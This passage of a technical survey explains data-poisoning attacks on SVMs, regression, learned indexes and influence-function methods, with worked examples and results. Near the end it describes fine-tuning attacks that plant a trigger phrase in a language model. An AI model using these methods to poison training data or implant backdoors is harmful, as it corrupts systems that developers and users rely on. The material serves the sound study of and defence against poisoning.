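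The attack also works with kernels, because the gradient depends on the direction of movement only through the derivative of K. For the linear kernel, the derivative of K(x_c, xᵢ) with respect to x_c is xᵢ. For the RBF kernel, K(x_c, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²), it is 2γK(x_c, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x_c). In both cases the attacker moves the actual input, such as the pixels of an image, which avoids the difficulty that Kloft and Laskov's attack has with kernels.

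With a linear kernel, the attacker also has to limit how far the point can move. The kernel's derivative with respect to the attack point is xᵢ wherever that point is, so the loss rises at a constant rate until an example crosses the edge of the margin, and there may be no peak near the data. In the worked example, moving the point right as well as up lets it keep its full weight for longer, so the boundary can tilt further. With an RBF kernel, a distant point has almost no effect on scores near the data, so the search can usually find a peak nearby.

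The loss that Biggio and colleagues call unbounded has a ceiling if C is fixed. Setting θ = 0 and b = 0 gives a training objective of C per point, so with n clean points and one attack point, the trained weights always satisfy ½‖θ‖² ≤ C(n + 1). But the attack point could be far outside any realistic range before the loss stopped rising.

In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) constrained the attacker's problem by giving each feature a lower and an upper bound. Together these bounds form a box. For an image, the natural bounds are the darkest and lightest possible pixel values.

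### The algorithm

The full attack has six steps:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a point from the class under attack and flip its label.
3. Add the point to the training data and update the SVM.
4. Calculate the gradient of the validation loss and move the point a small fixed distance in that direction.
5. If the point has left the box, move it back to the boundary of the box.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss increases by less than a chosen threshold.

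Biggio and colleagues updated the SVM with an incremental method that Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio published in 2001. It adjusts an existing solution when the data changes, which is faster than retraining from scratch after every step. Biggio and colleagues kept the step length fixed because they had no easy way to calculate the largest step that would leave the three sets unchanged. Testing several lengths at each step could have taken too much computation, because it would have meant updating the SVM over long moves.

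Biggio, Nelson and Laskov inserted several points by repeating the attack, adding one point each time. They acknowledged that optimising all the points together might do more damage.

### Results on two Gaussians

In the first experiment, Biggio and colleagues drew two classes from Gaussian distributions in the plane, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. Each class had 25 training points and 500 validation points. Because the data had only two features, they could train an SVM with the attack point at positions throughout a square, map the resulting loss, and compare the path of the attack with the map.

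With the RBF kernel, the attack reached a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the point in the box with the highest classification error. With the linear kernel, it ended at a corner of the box. The maps also showed that the hinge loss was a good proxy for the classification error.

The damage was modest. The maps in the proceedings version show errors reaching about 6% for the linear kernel and 3.5% for the RBF kernel, while even the best boundary for these distributions misclassifies about 2.6% of examples. The attack added one point to 50, so the poisoned share was ε = 2%.

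### Results on handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. They trained each SVM on 100 images, gave the attacker 500 validation images, and measured the final error on all of MNIST's test images of the two digits.

In the runs shown in the paper, a single attack point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started from an ordinary mislabelled image, and moving that point raised the error well above the level the unmodified image caused. As the images changed, the lower part of a 7 straightened to look more like a 1, the bottom of a 9 became rounder, like that of an 8, and a ring of noise appeared around a 4, making it resemble a 0.

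These were favourable runs because, as Biggio and colleagues explained in 2014, they had started each single-point attack five times and kept the best result. In a separate experiment without restarts, they inserted up to about 8% attack points and averaged the results over many random training sets. The error rose steadily with the number of attack points but varied a lot between runs. To reach an error of 15–20%, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data, or roughly four to six points instead of one.

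The training sets also had only 100 clean points, so one inserted point equaled 1% of the clean data. The experiment does not show what adding one point (0.01%) or 100 points (1%) would do to a set of 10,000 images. Ramirez and colleagues repeat the 15–20% figure in their survey without mentioning the size of the training set, which makes SVMs look more fragile than the experiment showed.

The attacker also knew every training image, could choose the inserted point's label, and faced no filter that checked the point. Biggio and colleagues regarded the free choice of label as an important practical limitation. In 2014 they suggested replacing the hinge loss with a bounded loss, so that no single point could contribute too much. Training would then be a non-convex problem, and its optimum would be harder to find.

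### Label flipping as a baseline

Label flipping is the usual comparison for attacks like this because it needs no search over features. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a 2011 study in which Biggio and colleagues flipped SVM training labels at random and by design. The damage depends heavily on which labels are flipped. Finding the most damaging set is computationally intractable in general, so Xiao and colleagues developed four approximate methods. They compared these with three simple rules, which flip labels at random, nearest to the decision boundary, or farthest from it.

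On one artificial data set with 200 training points, flipping 20 well-chosen labels raised the error of an RBF-kernel SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. On five real data sets with 500 training points each, flipping 20% of the labels with Xiao and colleagues' methods brought the error close to 50%, about as bad as guessing, while the simple rules barely reached 30%. Flipping the labels of the farthest points worked fairly well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF-kernel ones.

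Well-chosen label flips do much better than random ones, so beating random flips is only a weak test of an attack. Comparing a single attack point with its own starting image was the same kind of weak test. Researchers still use label flipping as a standard attack. For example, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) applies it to linear SVMs and two other kinds of classifier.

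### Later tests of the attack

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, tested whether attacking a linear classifier requires so much calculation. Their alternative does not use the trained model. It combines existing examples of one class to make a point where that class is densest, then gives the point the other class's label. They compared it with the 2012 attack on linear SVMs, using 400 training images of the digits 9 and 8, or 4 and 0, and 1,000 validation images.

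With C = 1, the simple method did about as much damage as the gradient attack, and with C = 100 it sometimes did more. The simple method took about 11 seconds to generate 100 points with C = 1, compared with 123 to 132 seconds for the gradient attack. These 100 points made up 20% of the enlarged training set, so ε was 25%. The two methods also gave similar results on colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

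The simple method placed its points far from where the gradient calculation would place a single point. Its success suggests that an attacker who adds many points one at a time by gradient ascent does much less damage than the best attack would. If so, the damage from the 2012 method is a poor estimate of the worst case.

Two years later, in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier evaluations for using very small data sets and no competing attacks. They ran four newer attacks on linear SVMs with no filter and a 3% poisoning rate. The strongest attack added less than 4 percentage points of error on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, about 9 points on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, and more than 30 points on the Enron spam data.

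Suya and colleagues did not run the 2012 attack, but their results show that its large effect on 100 images of 7 and 1 does not hold in general for the task of telling those digits apart. They attribute the differences in damage to the data. Poisoning does less damage when the classes are far apart with little spread, and when the permitted attack points cannot lie far out in directions that matter to the classifier.

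An attack point can also look ordinary until a defender considers its label. Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, used the 2012 method to generate between 25 and 125 points and added them to 2,500 MNIST images of 0 and 1. The points were not outliers by their pixels alone, so Laishram and Phoha grouped the images by their pixels, added the label as a feature with a large weight, and removed images that were then far from the rest of their group. They report that this removed most of the attack points. The attack was not designed to evade a filter, and a more careful attack might avoid this one. Steinhardt and colleagues also found the 2012 attack weak against a filter.

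Calculating the worst possible attack remains difficult even for a linear model. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) studied logistic regression, which uses a smooth loss instead of the hinge loss. They fixed the number of inserted points and their labels, confined each feature to the range from 0 to 1, and searched for the features that would most increase the loss on the clean training data. On most of their eight data sets, attacks found by local search noticeably reduced the classifier's accuracy. By rewriting the problem, they also obtained much tighter upper limits on the damage within a fixed computing time, but it was still difficult to prove that an attack was the worst possible.

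## Mei and Zhu (2015): poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

Biggio and colleagues fixed the attacker's budget and looked for the most damaging position. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) instead assume that the attacker wants a particular model and looks for the smallest change to the training data that makes the learner produce it.

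Mei and Zhu's single optimisation problem covers many learners and many kinds of attack, including inserted points. But all three of their demonstrations edit examples already in the training set, so the results do not show how many points an attacker would have to insert. Later work shows this for some learners.

### The attacker's cost

Let D₀ be the original training set, D the training set after the attack, and θ(D) the model that the learner produces from D. The attacker minimises

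R(θ(D)) + E(D, D₀).

The first term, the attacker's risk, measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For an attacker with a target model θ*, it can be the distance ‖θ(D) − θ*‖. The second term, the attacker's effort, measures the size of the change to the data, on the assumption that larger changes are easier to detect. The attacker may also face hard limits, such as changing at most B examples.

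The learner chooses the parameters θ(D) that minimise the training objective on D. The attacker's problem contains this minimisation as a constraint, which makes it a bilevel problem. The attacker chooses the data at the upper level, and the learner chooses the parameters at the lower level.

*Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, a second paper by Mei and Zhu (2015), distinguishes "attractive" attacks, which pull the model towards a target, from "repulsive" ones, which push it as far as possible from the original. The attacks in earlier sections that are designed only to raise the error are closer to the second kind. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the worst case in their game, with a fixed number of inserted points, is also a bilevel problem.

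### Poisoning as teaching

The formulation comes from machine teaching, which studies how to choose training examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the right answer. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate it with a threshold between 0 and 1. A learner given random labelled examples needs about 1,000 to locate the threshold to within 0.001, while a learner that can choose which examples to have labelled needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two, one just below it and one just above. In a poisoning attack, the attacker is the teacher and the victim's learning algorithm is the student.

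The teacher has to know the learner's algorithm. One example on the line is enough to teach a line through the origin to a least-squares learner. Ridge regression penalises large slopes, so the teacher has to place the example further from zero to compensate. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a teacher who wants a slope of 1 supplies the single point (1, 2), which is correct if the penalty weight is 1. If the weight is actually 2, the learner arrives at a slope of 2/3. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the learning algorithm, and they call this a strong assumption and a starting point.

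A teacher usually chooses the whole training set, but an attacker who can only add points also has to outweigh the clean data, which makes poisoning by insertion harder than ordinary teaching in this respect.

### Reducing two levels to one

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so Mei and Zhu restricted themselves to learners with a convex training objective and to data the attacker can change continuously, such as features or numerical responses. They left label flips for later work.

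For these learners, the KKT conditions hold exactly when the parameters are optimal. The attacker can therefore replace the requirement that θ minimise the training objective on D with the KKT equations and inequalities, which leaves only one optimisation problem to solve.

The equations also show how the model responds to a small change in the data. Write them as f(D, θ) = 0. If D changes by dD, then θ has to change by some dθ that keeps f at zero. By the implicit function theorem,

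dθ = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂f/∂D) dD,

provided that f is smooth and the matrix ∂f/∂θ has an inverse. Biggio and colleagues' gradient for one point and an SVM rests on the same idea. Mei and Zhu apply it to every value the attacker may change, all at once. As in the 2012 attack, the attacker alternates small gradient steps with retraining. (The published update adds the gradient of the total cost, which would raise the cost. It should subtract it.)

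A least-squares line through the origin shows the calculation in miniature. Its slope θ satisfies

Σ xᵢ(θxᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.

Here ∂f/∂θ is Σxᵢ² and ∂f/∂yᵢ is −xᵢ. Raising the response yᵢ by one unit therefore changes the slope by xᵢ/Σxᵢ², so the points with xᵢ furthest from zero have the most influence.

### Wine and spam

In the first demonstration, the learner was a linear SVM trained on 1,600 wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a label for good or poor quality. The attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only measurement that mattered. For the target model, Mei and Zhu used the weights of a second SVM, which they trained to predict whether a wine's alcohol content was above average. The attacker could change any measurement of any wine, but not the labels.

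The attack reduced the risk to zero with an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved every wine to the nearest position where it had no hinge loss under the target weights, took an effort of 515. Effort is proportional to the squared distance between the old and new data, so the first attack moved the data about 15% less far.

The second demonstration used logistic regression on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, mostly word frequencies. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. A simple way to do this is to set the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email, which takes an effort of 390. Mei and Zhu's attack reached the same weights with an effort of 232, mainly by lowering the word's frequency in spam and raising it in legitimate emails.

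Both experiments measured only the distance to the target weights. Mei and Zhu did not report how many more errors the poisoned classifiers made, and the risk ignored the constant b, which also affects where the boundary lies. The effort figures also cannot be converted into a share of the data poisoned, because the attacker could make changes throughout the data set.

### Lake ice and two measures of effort

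The third demonstration used the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through the 101 points slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. The attacker wanted to hide this trend by changing the recorded numbers of days.

Mei and Zhu solved this problem exactly for two measures of effort. When effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack changes each point in proportion to its distance from the middle year, which tilts the whole record. When effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes a single point at the end of the record by a large amount.

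Three points are enough to see how this works. Take x = −1, 0, 1 with responses y = 1, 0, −1, so that the slope is −1. The attacker can flatten the line in either of these ways:

| Attack | Changes to the responses | New responses | Sum of squared changes | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt every point | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change one point | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 2 |

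Squared effort favours the tilt, because one change of 2 counts as much as four changes of 1. Under absolute effort, the two attacks tie in this small example, but they no longer tie if the points (−2, 2) and (2, −2) are added. Tilting all five points then requires a total absolute change of 6, while raising only the response at x = 2 flattens the line with a change of 5. Absolute effort counts each unit of change equally wherever the attacker makes it, so the attacker does best to put all the change into the point where a unit moves the slope most.

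For the lake's slope of −0.1, the first attack takes about 5 days of ice off 1900, adds about 5 to 2000, and changes the years in between by less. The second adds about 172 days to 2000 alone. Both attacks produce an equally flat line, but anyone who looked at the record would notice the second.

### Correcting the claim of convexity

Mei and Zhu stated that their SVM attack was a convex problem and cited a proof in Mei and Zhu (2014), a technical report with the same title. If the problem were convex, a gradient search could not get stuck at an inferior solution. Steinhardt and colleagues report in a footnote that Mei and Zhu later told them the claim was incorrect.

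The SVM example from the previous section shows that the attacker's risk need not be convex in the position of the poisoned point. A point labelled negative moves from (1, 0) up to (1, h), and the trained weight on the second feature is −h until h reaches √2, then −2/h. Suppose the attacker wants this weight to be −1. The risk is zero at h = 1 and h = 2 but positive in between, which is impossible for a convex function.

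Including the effort doesn't remove the problem. With effort weighted as in the wine experiment, the attacker's objective has one minimum of about 0.045 near h = 0.91 and another of about 0.159 near h = 1.64. A search that starts above √2, or jumps there from below, can end at the second minimum, where the objective is more than three times as large.

The word "optimal" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for the SVM result. An effort of 370 was enough to reach the target, but an attack requiring less effort may exist. The word may also be too strong for the logistic regression result, since Costa and colleagues note that Mei and Zhu did not certify that attack as globally optimal. This doubt does not apply to the lake attacks, because they come from exact formulas. Local minima may also explain why gradient attacks did badly against a filter in Steinhardt and colleagues' tests.

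### Finding the edited data

Mei and Zhu left defences for future work, but argued that robust learning, as researchers then used the term, was unsuited to defending against poisoning. Those methods assume clean training data and prepare the model for corrupted inputs after training. If the training data is already poisoned, they guard against further corruption of data that is already corrupted, and the resulting model is likely to be less useful.

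Their alternative was to work out an optimal attack and direct human analysts to the data it would probably change. On the lake data, analysts would check the years at the ends of the record. On the wine data, they might notice good wines with far too much alcohol, and on the email data, legitimate emails that kept mentioning credit.

This depends on correctly guessing how the attacker measures effort. Checking the end of the lake record would expose an attacker who had added 172 days to one year, but it would help much less against the tilt, which changes no year by more than about 5 days.

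### What changes when the attacker can only insert points

In the three-point example, an attacker can flatten the fitted line through the origin by inserting one point, without changing the existing data. The slope is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ², and its numerator is −2. Inserting (1, 2) adds 2 to the numerator, which makes the slope zero. Any point with x·y = 2 has the same effect, including (20, 0.1). If the line may also have an intercept, a point inserted at x = 1 needs a response of 8/3 to flatten it.

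Li, Lai and Cui, in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, derived an exact formula for the best single point to insert to change one coefficient of a least-squares model. They limited the length of the vector made up of the point's features and response. Applied to the three-point example, the formula gives (√2, √2) as the shortest vector that flattens the line, with length 2, compared with 2.24 for the point (1, 2). The formula gives a proved limit on what one inserted point can do, but only for one coefficient of a least-squares model.

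Mei and Zhu's second paper also contains an attack that inserts points, this time against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The attacker has a pool of positive examples, each with a cost, and inserts some of them within a budget. An inserted example changes the label from negative to positive for inputs that are closer to it than to any clean example. These regions can overlap, so an example can add less damage when others are already in place. An attacker who keeps adding the example with the best ratio of new damage to cost is therefore guaranteed at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the greatest possible damage.

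For other learners, an attacker can produce some target parameters only with enough inserted points. Lu, Kamath and Yu derived a threshold below which no choice of inserted points can produce the target parameters. This threshold is easy to compute for several popular models.

The SVM from the first section has a threshold of this kind. It was trained with C = 1 on ten negative points at −1 and ten positive points at +1, which gave a score of x. Suppose the attacker wants to reverse it exactly, to a score of −x. For any trained SVM,

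‖θ‖² = Σ αᵢyᵢ·score(xᵢ).

At the target, the left side is 1. Every clean point is on the wrong side with full weight and contributes −1 to the sum, totalling −20, so the inserted points must contribute 21. Each inserted point can contribute at most 1 wherever it is placed, because its weight is at most 1 and any point with a non-zero weight has y·score ≤ 1. The weights of the two classes must also balance, which raises the minimum from 21 points to 22. The attacker can reach this minimum with eleven positive points at −1 and eleven negative points at +1.

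However, an attacker who only wants wrong answers needs far fewer points. Inserting a positive point at −12 and a negative one at +12 produces a score of −x/12. This score has the same boundary as −x and labels every input as −x does, so all twenty clean points are misclassified. The number of points needed to reach a target model can therefore be much larger than the number needed to do the same damage.

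Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, developed a general method for inserting points to steer training towards a target model. The attacker trains a model on the current data, finds the point where that model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most, inserts that point, and repeats. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, they proved that the trained model gets arbitrarily close to any target that training could produce. They also proved a lower bound on the number of points required to reach a given target. The convergence result applies as the number of inserted points grows, so it does not identify the most damaging attack for a small, fixed number of points.

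Costa and colleagues do use a fixed budget in their attacks on logistic regression. They trained the model on 30% of the emails in Spambase, and adding 5% more points to that training set lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Some of the added points might not correspond to a real email.

### Regression on ranks: a 2026 result

Researchers have come closer to a full answer for learned indexes, which databases use to speed up searches. A database often stores its keys, such as customer numbers, in sorted order, and a learned index predicts a key's position, or rank, from its value. Many of these indexes use linear regression with the key as x and the rank as y. A poor prediction means a longer search around the predicted position.

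Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, showed how to poison this regression by inserting keys. The attacker has less freedom than in ordinary regression, because the other keys determine an inserted key's rank. But each insertion raises the rank of every larger key by one, so one new point changes the responses of many existing points.

They proposed trying every unused position next to an existing key and choosing the one that most increased the regression's mean squared error. To insert several keys, they repeated this step. They did not prove that either method was optimal. In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) proved that the method for one key is optimal, but that repeating it for several keys is not always optimal.

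The proof for one inserted key uses the gap between two neighbouring keys. No ranks change while the inserted key moves within this gap. Sato and colleagues showed that, as the key moves across the gap, the error either rises, falls, or falls and then rises. In each case the error is highest at one end of the gap, so the attacker only needs to check positions next to existing keys.

One of their examples has the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The mean squared error is about 0.13 on the clean data, and the best single insertion, at 12, raises it to 0.30. Repeating the step inserts 10 as well and raises the error to 0.56. But the best pair is 37 and 38, which raises the error to 0.60 and does not include 12.

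Sato and colleagues proved that in an optimal attack that inserts several keys, each inserted key is adjacent to an existing key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other inserted keys. This leaves few enough possibilities to find the exact optimum for 50 keys and up to five insertions.

For larger sets, they derived an upper bound on the error any attack can cause. They relaxed the problem by allowing duplicate keys and fixing the slope before the attacker chose the insertions, changes that can only help the attacker. In 3,000 tests with 1,000 keys each, the bound was on average 3% higher than the error from the repeated one-key attack, and never more than 25% higher. That attack was therefore close to the worst case in these tests, though it is not always optimal.

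These results apply to a single linear regression that predicts ranks and minimises squared error. The attacker knows all the keys and can insert only new keys that lie between the smallest and largest existing ones. A complete learned index combines many such regressions, and Sato and colleagues did not extend the bound to the whole structure. In their experiments, adding 4% more keys raised the squared error by up to ten times, and adding 20% made lookups in a single regression take up to 1.6 times as long.

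The inserted keys sit beside legitimate ones, so Sato and colleagues expect outlier-resistant methods to have difficulty with them. They suggest that a defender use the upper bound instead. For example, if an index can tolerate a tenfold increase in error, the defender can calculate a number of insertions that is guaranteed to keep the error within that limit.

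## Koh and Liang (2017): estimating a point's effect with influence functions

Both Biggio and colleagues and Mei and Zhu calculated how a trained model responds when an attacker changes its training data slightly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used the same mathematics to estimate how much any training point affects any prediction, without retraining the model. Researchers in robust statistics developed the influence function in the 1970s to study how much an estimate depends on individual observations.

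Koh and Liang mainly wanted to explain why a model makes a particular prediction, but an attacker can also use their estimate to choose how to change a training point. They could reverse an image classifier's answer on 57% of the test images it had classified correctly, altering one training image for each test image. The estimate is only an approximation, so it does not give a proven limit on the damage. It is least reliable for large groups of points and for neural networks.

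### Deriving the estimate

Suppose the parameters θ minimise R, the average loss on n training points, including any regularisation. At the minimum, the gradient of R is zero. If an attacker adds a point z with a small weight w, the parameters move by some amount Δ to a new minimum, where

∇R(θ + Δ) + w∇ℓ(z, θ + Δ) = 0.

Here ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on the new point. For small Δ, ∇R(θ + Δ) is approximately HΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. This matrix describes the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters leave the minimum in each direction. The gradient on the new point hardly changes over such a short distance, so

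HΔ + w∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0.

An ordinary inserted point has the same weight as every other point, 1/n. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −(1/n)·H⁻¹·∇ℓ(z).

A point that the model fits badly has a large gradient and moves the parameters further. The parameters also move further in directions of low curvature, where the existing data constrains them only weakly.

The ten negative points at −1 from the first section show how accurate this estimate is. Their mean minimises the average of ½(x − θ)², which has a curvature of 1. For a point inserted at 21, the gradient is −1 − 21 = −22, so the predicted shift is 22/10 = 2.2. The mean actually moves from −1 to +1, a shift of 2.0. The prediction is too large because H leaves out the inserted point's curvature. Including it means dividing by 11 instead of 10, which gives the correct shift.

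### From the parameters to the test loss

To estimate the effect on a test point, Koh and Liang multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of the test loss:

change in test loss ≈ −(1/n)·∇ℓ(z_test)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇ℓ(z).

For a large model, H is too large to form or invert. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_test) with methods that only need to multiply H by a vector. They do this once for each test point, and estimating each training point's effect then takes one more inner product.

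An attacker also wants to know where to move a point that is already in the training set. Differentiating with respect to its features x gives

−(1/n)·∇ℓ(z_test)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇ₓ∇_θ ℓ(z),

where ∇ₓ∇_θ ℓ(z) describes how the point's gradient changes as its features change. Moving the features in this direction raises the test loss fastest.

For a smooth, strictly convex training loss, this derivative is exact at the current position. In the example, n is now 11, and the formula correctly gives a change in the mean of 1/11 for every unit the inserted point moves. The approximation error comes from adding or removing a whole point, or from taking a long step.

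### The two earlier attacks as special cases

Mei and Zhu wrote the learner's optimality conditions as f(D, θ) = 0. For an unconstrained learner with a smooth loss, f is the gradient of the training objective. Its derivative with respect to θ is therefore H, and its derivative with respect to a point's features is ∇ₓ∇_θ ℓ(z), apart from a factor of n. Substituting these derivatives into Mei and Zhu's formula for dθ gives the influence formula.

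The SVM needs more care because the hinge loss has a corner at y·score = 1 and no curvature anywhere else. Koh and Liang replaced it with a smooth curve,

t·log(1 + exp((1 − y·score)/t)),

which approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. The curvature then concentrates at the corner, where the margin points lie. H becomes very large in any direction that would change a margin point's score, so H⁻¹ rules out such changes. Biggio and colleagues imposed the same condition when they required every margin point to stay on the edge.

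In the earlier two-feature example, moving the attack point slightly sideways does not change the model. Without the curvature at the corner, the formula would wrongly predict that this move changes the first weight.

Koh and Liang saw a similar error when they trained an SVM to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. When they set the curvature at the corner to zero, their estimates of the effect of removing a training image were far too high. With the smooth curve and t = 0.001, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

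### Altering photographs of dogs and fish

Koh and Liang tested the attack on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. The classifier used Inception v3, a pretrained image-recognition network, to convert each photograph into a list of features. They trained only the top layer, which amounts to logistic regression on the features, and kept the rest of the network fixed. The training set had 900 photographs of each animal.

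For each test image, they chose one or more training images and repeated three steps 100 times:

1. Calculate how each pixel of the training image affects the loss on the test image.
2. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Undo any change large enough to alter the image's 8-bit version, then retrain the top layer.

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the changes were so small that rounding to these values removed them. The altered photographs therefore looked identical to the originals. But an attacker would have to supply them at higher precision, because saving them as 8-bit files would undo the attack.

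The original classifier was right about 591 of 600 test images. Koh and Liang attacked each of those 591, starting from the clean training set each time.

| Training images altered | Share of the 1,800 training images | Test predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 335 of 591 (57%) |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 590 of 591 |

The attacks were targeted, and each flipped prediction came from a different altered training set, so these figures do not mean that altering ten images ruined the classifier. Koh and Liang also attacked 30 photographs of Koh's dog together, and altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of them. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image.

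The attack succeeded partly because the training data constrained the classifier so little. Inception produces 2,048 features per photograph, so 1,800 photographs leave at least 248 directions in which the training data does not vary. Koh and Liang found that the attack moved images in directions of low variance, and they expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

A defender who looked at the features might notice the attack. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class centre when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in Inception's features.

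Koh and Liang edited existing images rather than inserting new ones, so their experiment does not show how many inserted images would have the same effect. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* later used the gradient to choose inserted points for an "influence attack" designed to pass outlier filters. Steinhardt and colleagues used the dog and fish photographs to test their certificates.

### Why large groups are harder to estimate

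The estimate can be very accurate for single points and simple models. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST digits, selected the 500 images with the most influence on one test image, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

For a group, the usual method is to add up the individual estimates. This ignores how the points change one another's effect. In the example with ten points at −1, the error grows quickly as the attacker inserts more points at 21:

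| Points inserted at 21 | Predicted shift of the mean | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 22.0 | 11.0 |

The predicted shift grows without limit, while the actual shift always stays below 22. When a defender removes points, the estimate is too low instead. After ten insertions the mean is 10, and the summed estimates predict that removing all ten points will move it by 5.5, about half the actual distance.

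Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a second-order correction that brought the estimates for linear models closer to the results of retraining. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed a correction that takes less computation. Their method recalculates the curvature with each point left out in turn and adds up the corrected estimates.

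They tested this with logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones stayed close to the results of retraining. On the dog and fish features, the ordinary estimates were accurate only with strong regularisation.

The correction helps much less with a coordinated attack. For the ten points at 21, it raises the predicted effect of removing them only from 5.5 to 5.8, because it accounts for the curvature each point adds alone, with the other nine copies still in the data. Rubinstein and Hopkins give an error bound that is small only if different training points affect the model in nearly unrelated directions. They do not expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

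### Accuracy in neural networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, so Koh and Liang added a constant to the curvature. On a small network with 2,616 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

However, they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies this "warm start" and stopping training before it reaches a minimum as the two large sources of disagreement between influence estimates and full retraining. *IMU* (2025), a paper on removing the effects of training data, describes an earlier study in which influence estimates for deep networks often failed to predict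 the results of retraining.

In language models, the estimates are informative but uneven. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They checked what share of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set. For their largest model, the best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant.

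Their test measures whether influence scores find relevant examples, which is easier than predicting the effect of changing those examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which the estimates matched the effects of such changes only weakly.

### Influence-guided attacks in 2026

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, extended Koh and Liang's image attack to a small neural network in which every layer was trainable. They altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and repeated the last of ten rounds of training. They did this for 200 test images, targeting each of the ten classes in turn. The model predicted the target class in 37% of cases, up from 10% before the attack.

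The starting figure is 10% because one of the ten targets was always the class the model already predicted. In the other 1,800 cases, the attack changed the prediction to the target 547 times, or about 30%. The attack's effect generally weakened when Rosser and colleagues repeated more of the training. Replacing the 100 images with copies of the test image labelled as the target class worked better, but the copies are much easier to spot. On a language model with 8 million parameters, the attack shifted probabilities but changed the top prediction at only about 0.1% of the positions tested.

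*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who adds a few examples to the data used to fine-tune a language model, so that a trigger phrase produces a chosen response, such as a refusal. The attacker chooses these examples from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates. The paper compares ways of choosing in three tests on LLaMA-3-8B, with two to five inserted examples and 100 or 200 clean ones. Each method could fine-tune and test the model 1,500 times.

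The strongest influence method found sets of examples that worked on 56% of triggered prompts on average, no better than the best of 1,500 random sets. A model that learned to score whole sets reached 77%. The influence method scored each example separately and added the scores, but the examples' effects were not additive. In the refusal test, four copies of the best single example had no effect, while four well-chosen different examples worked 76% of the time.

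Searching more candidates for high influence scores could even weaken the attack. On a smaller model, enlarging the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates raised the scores of the chosen examples but lowered the attack's success from 36% to 16%. Across the LLaMA tests, success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples the attacker inserted, so testing a few random sets can greatly underestimate how successful an attack with a given number of points can be.

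### Using influence to find poisoned points

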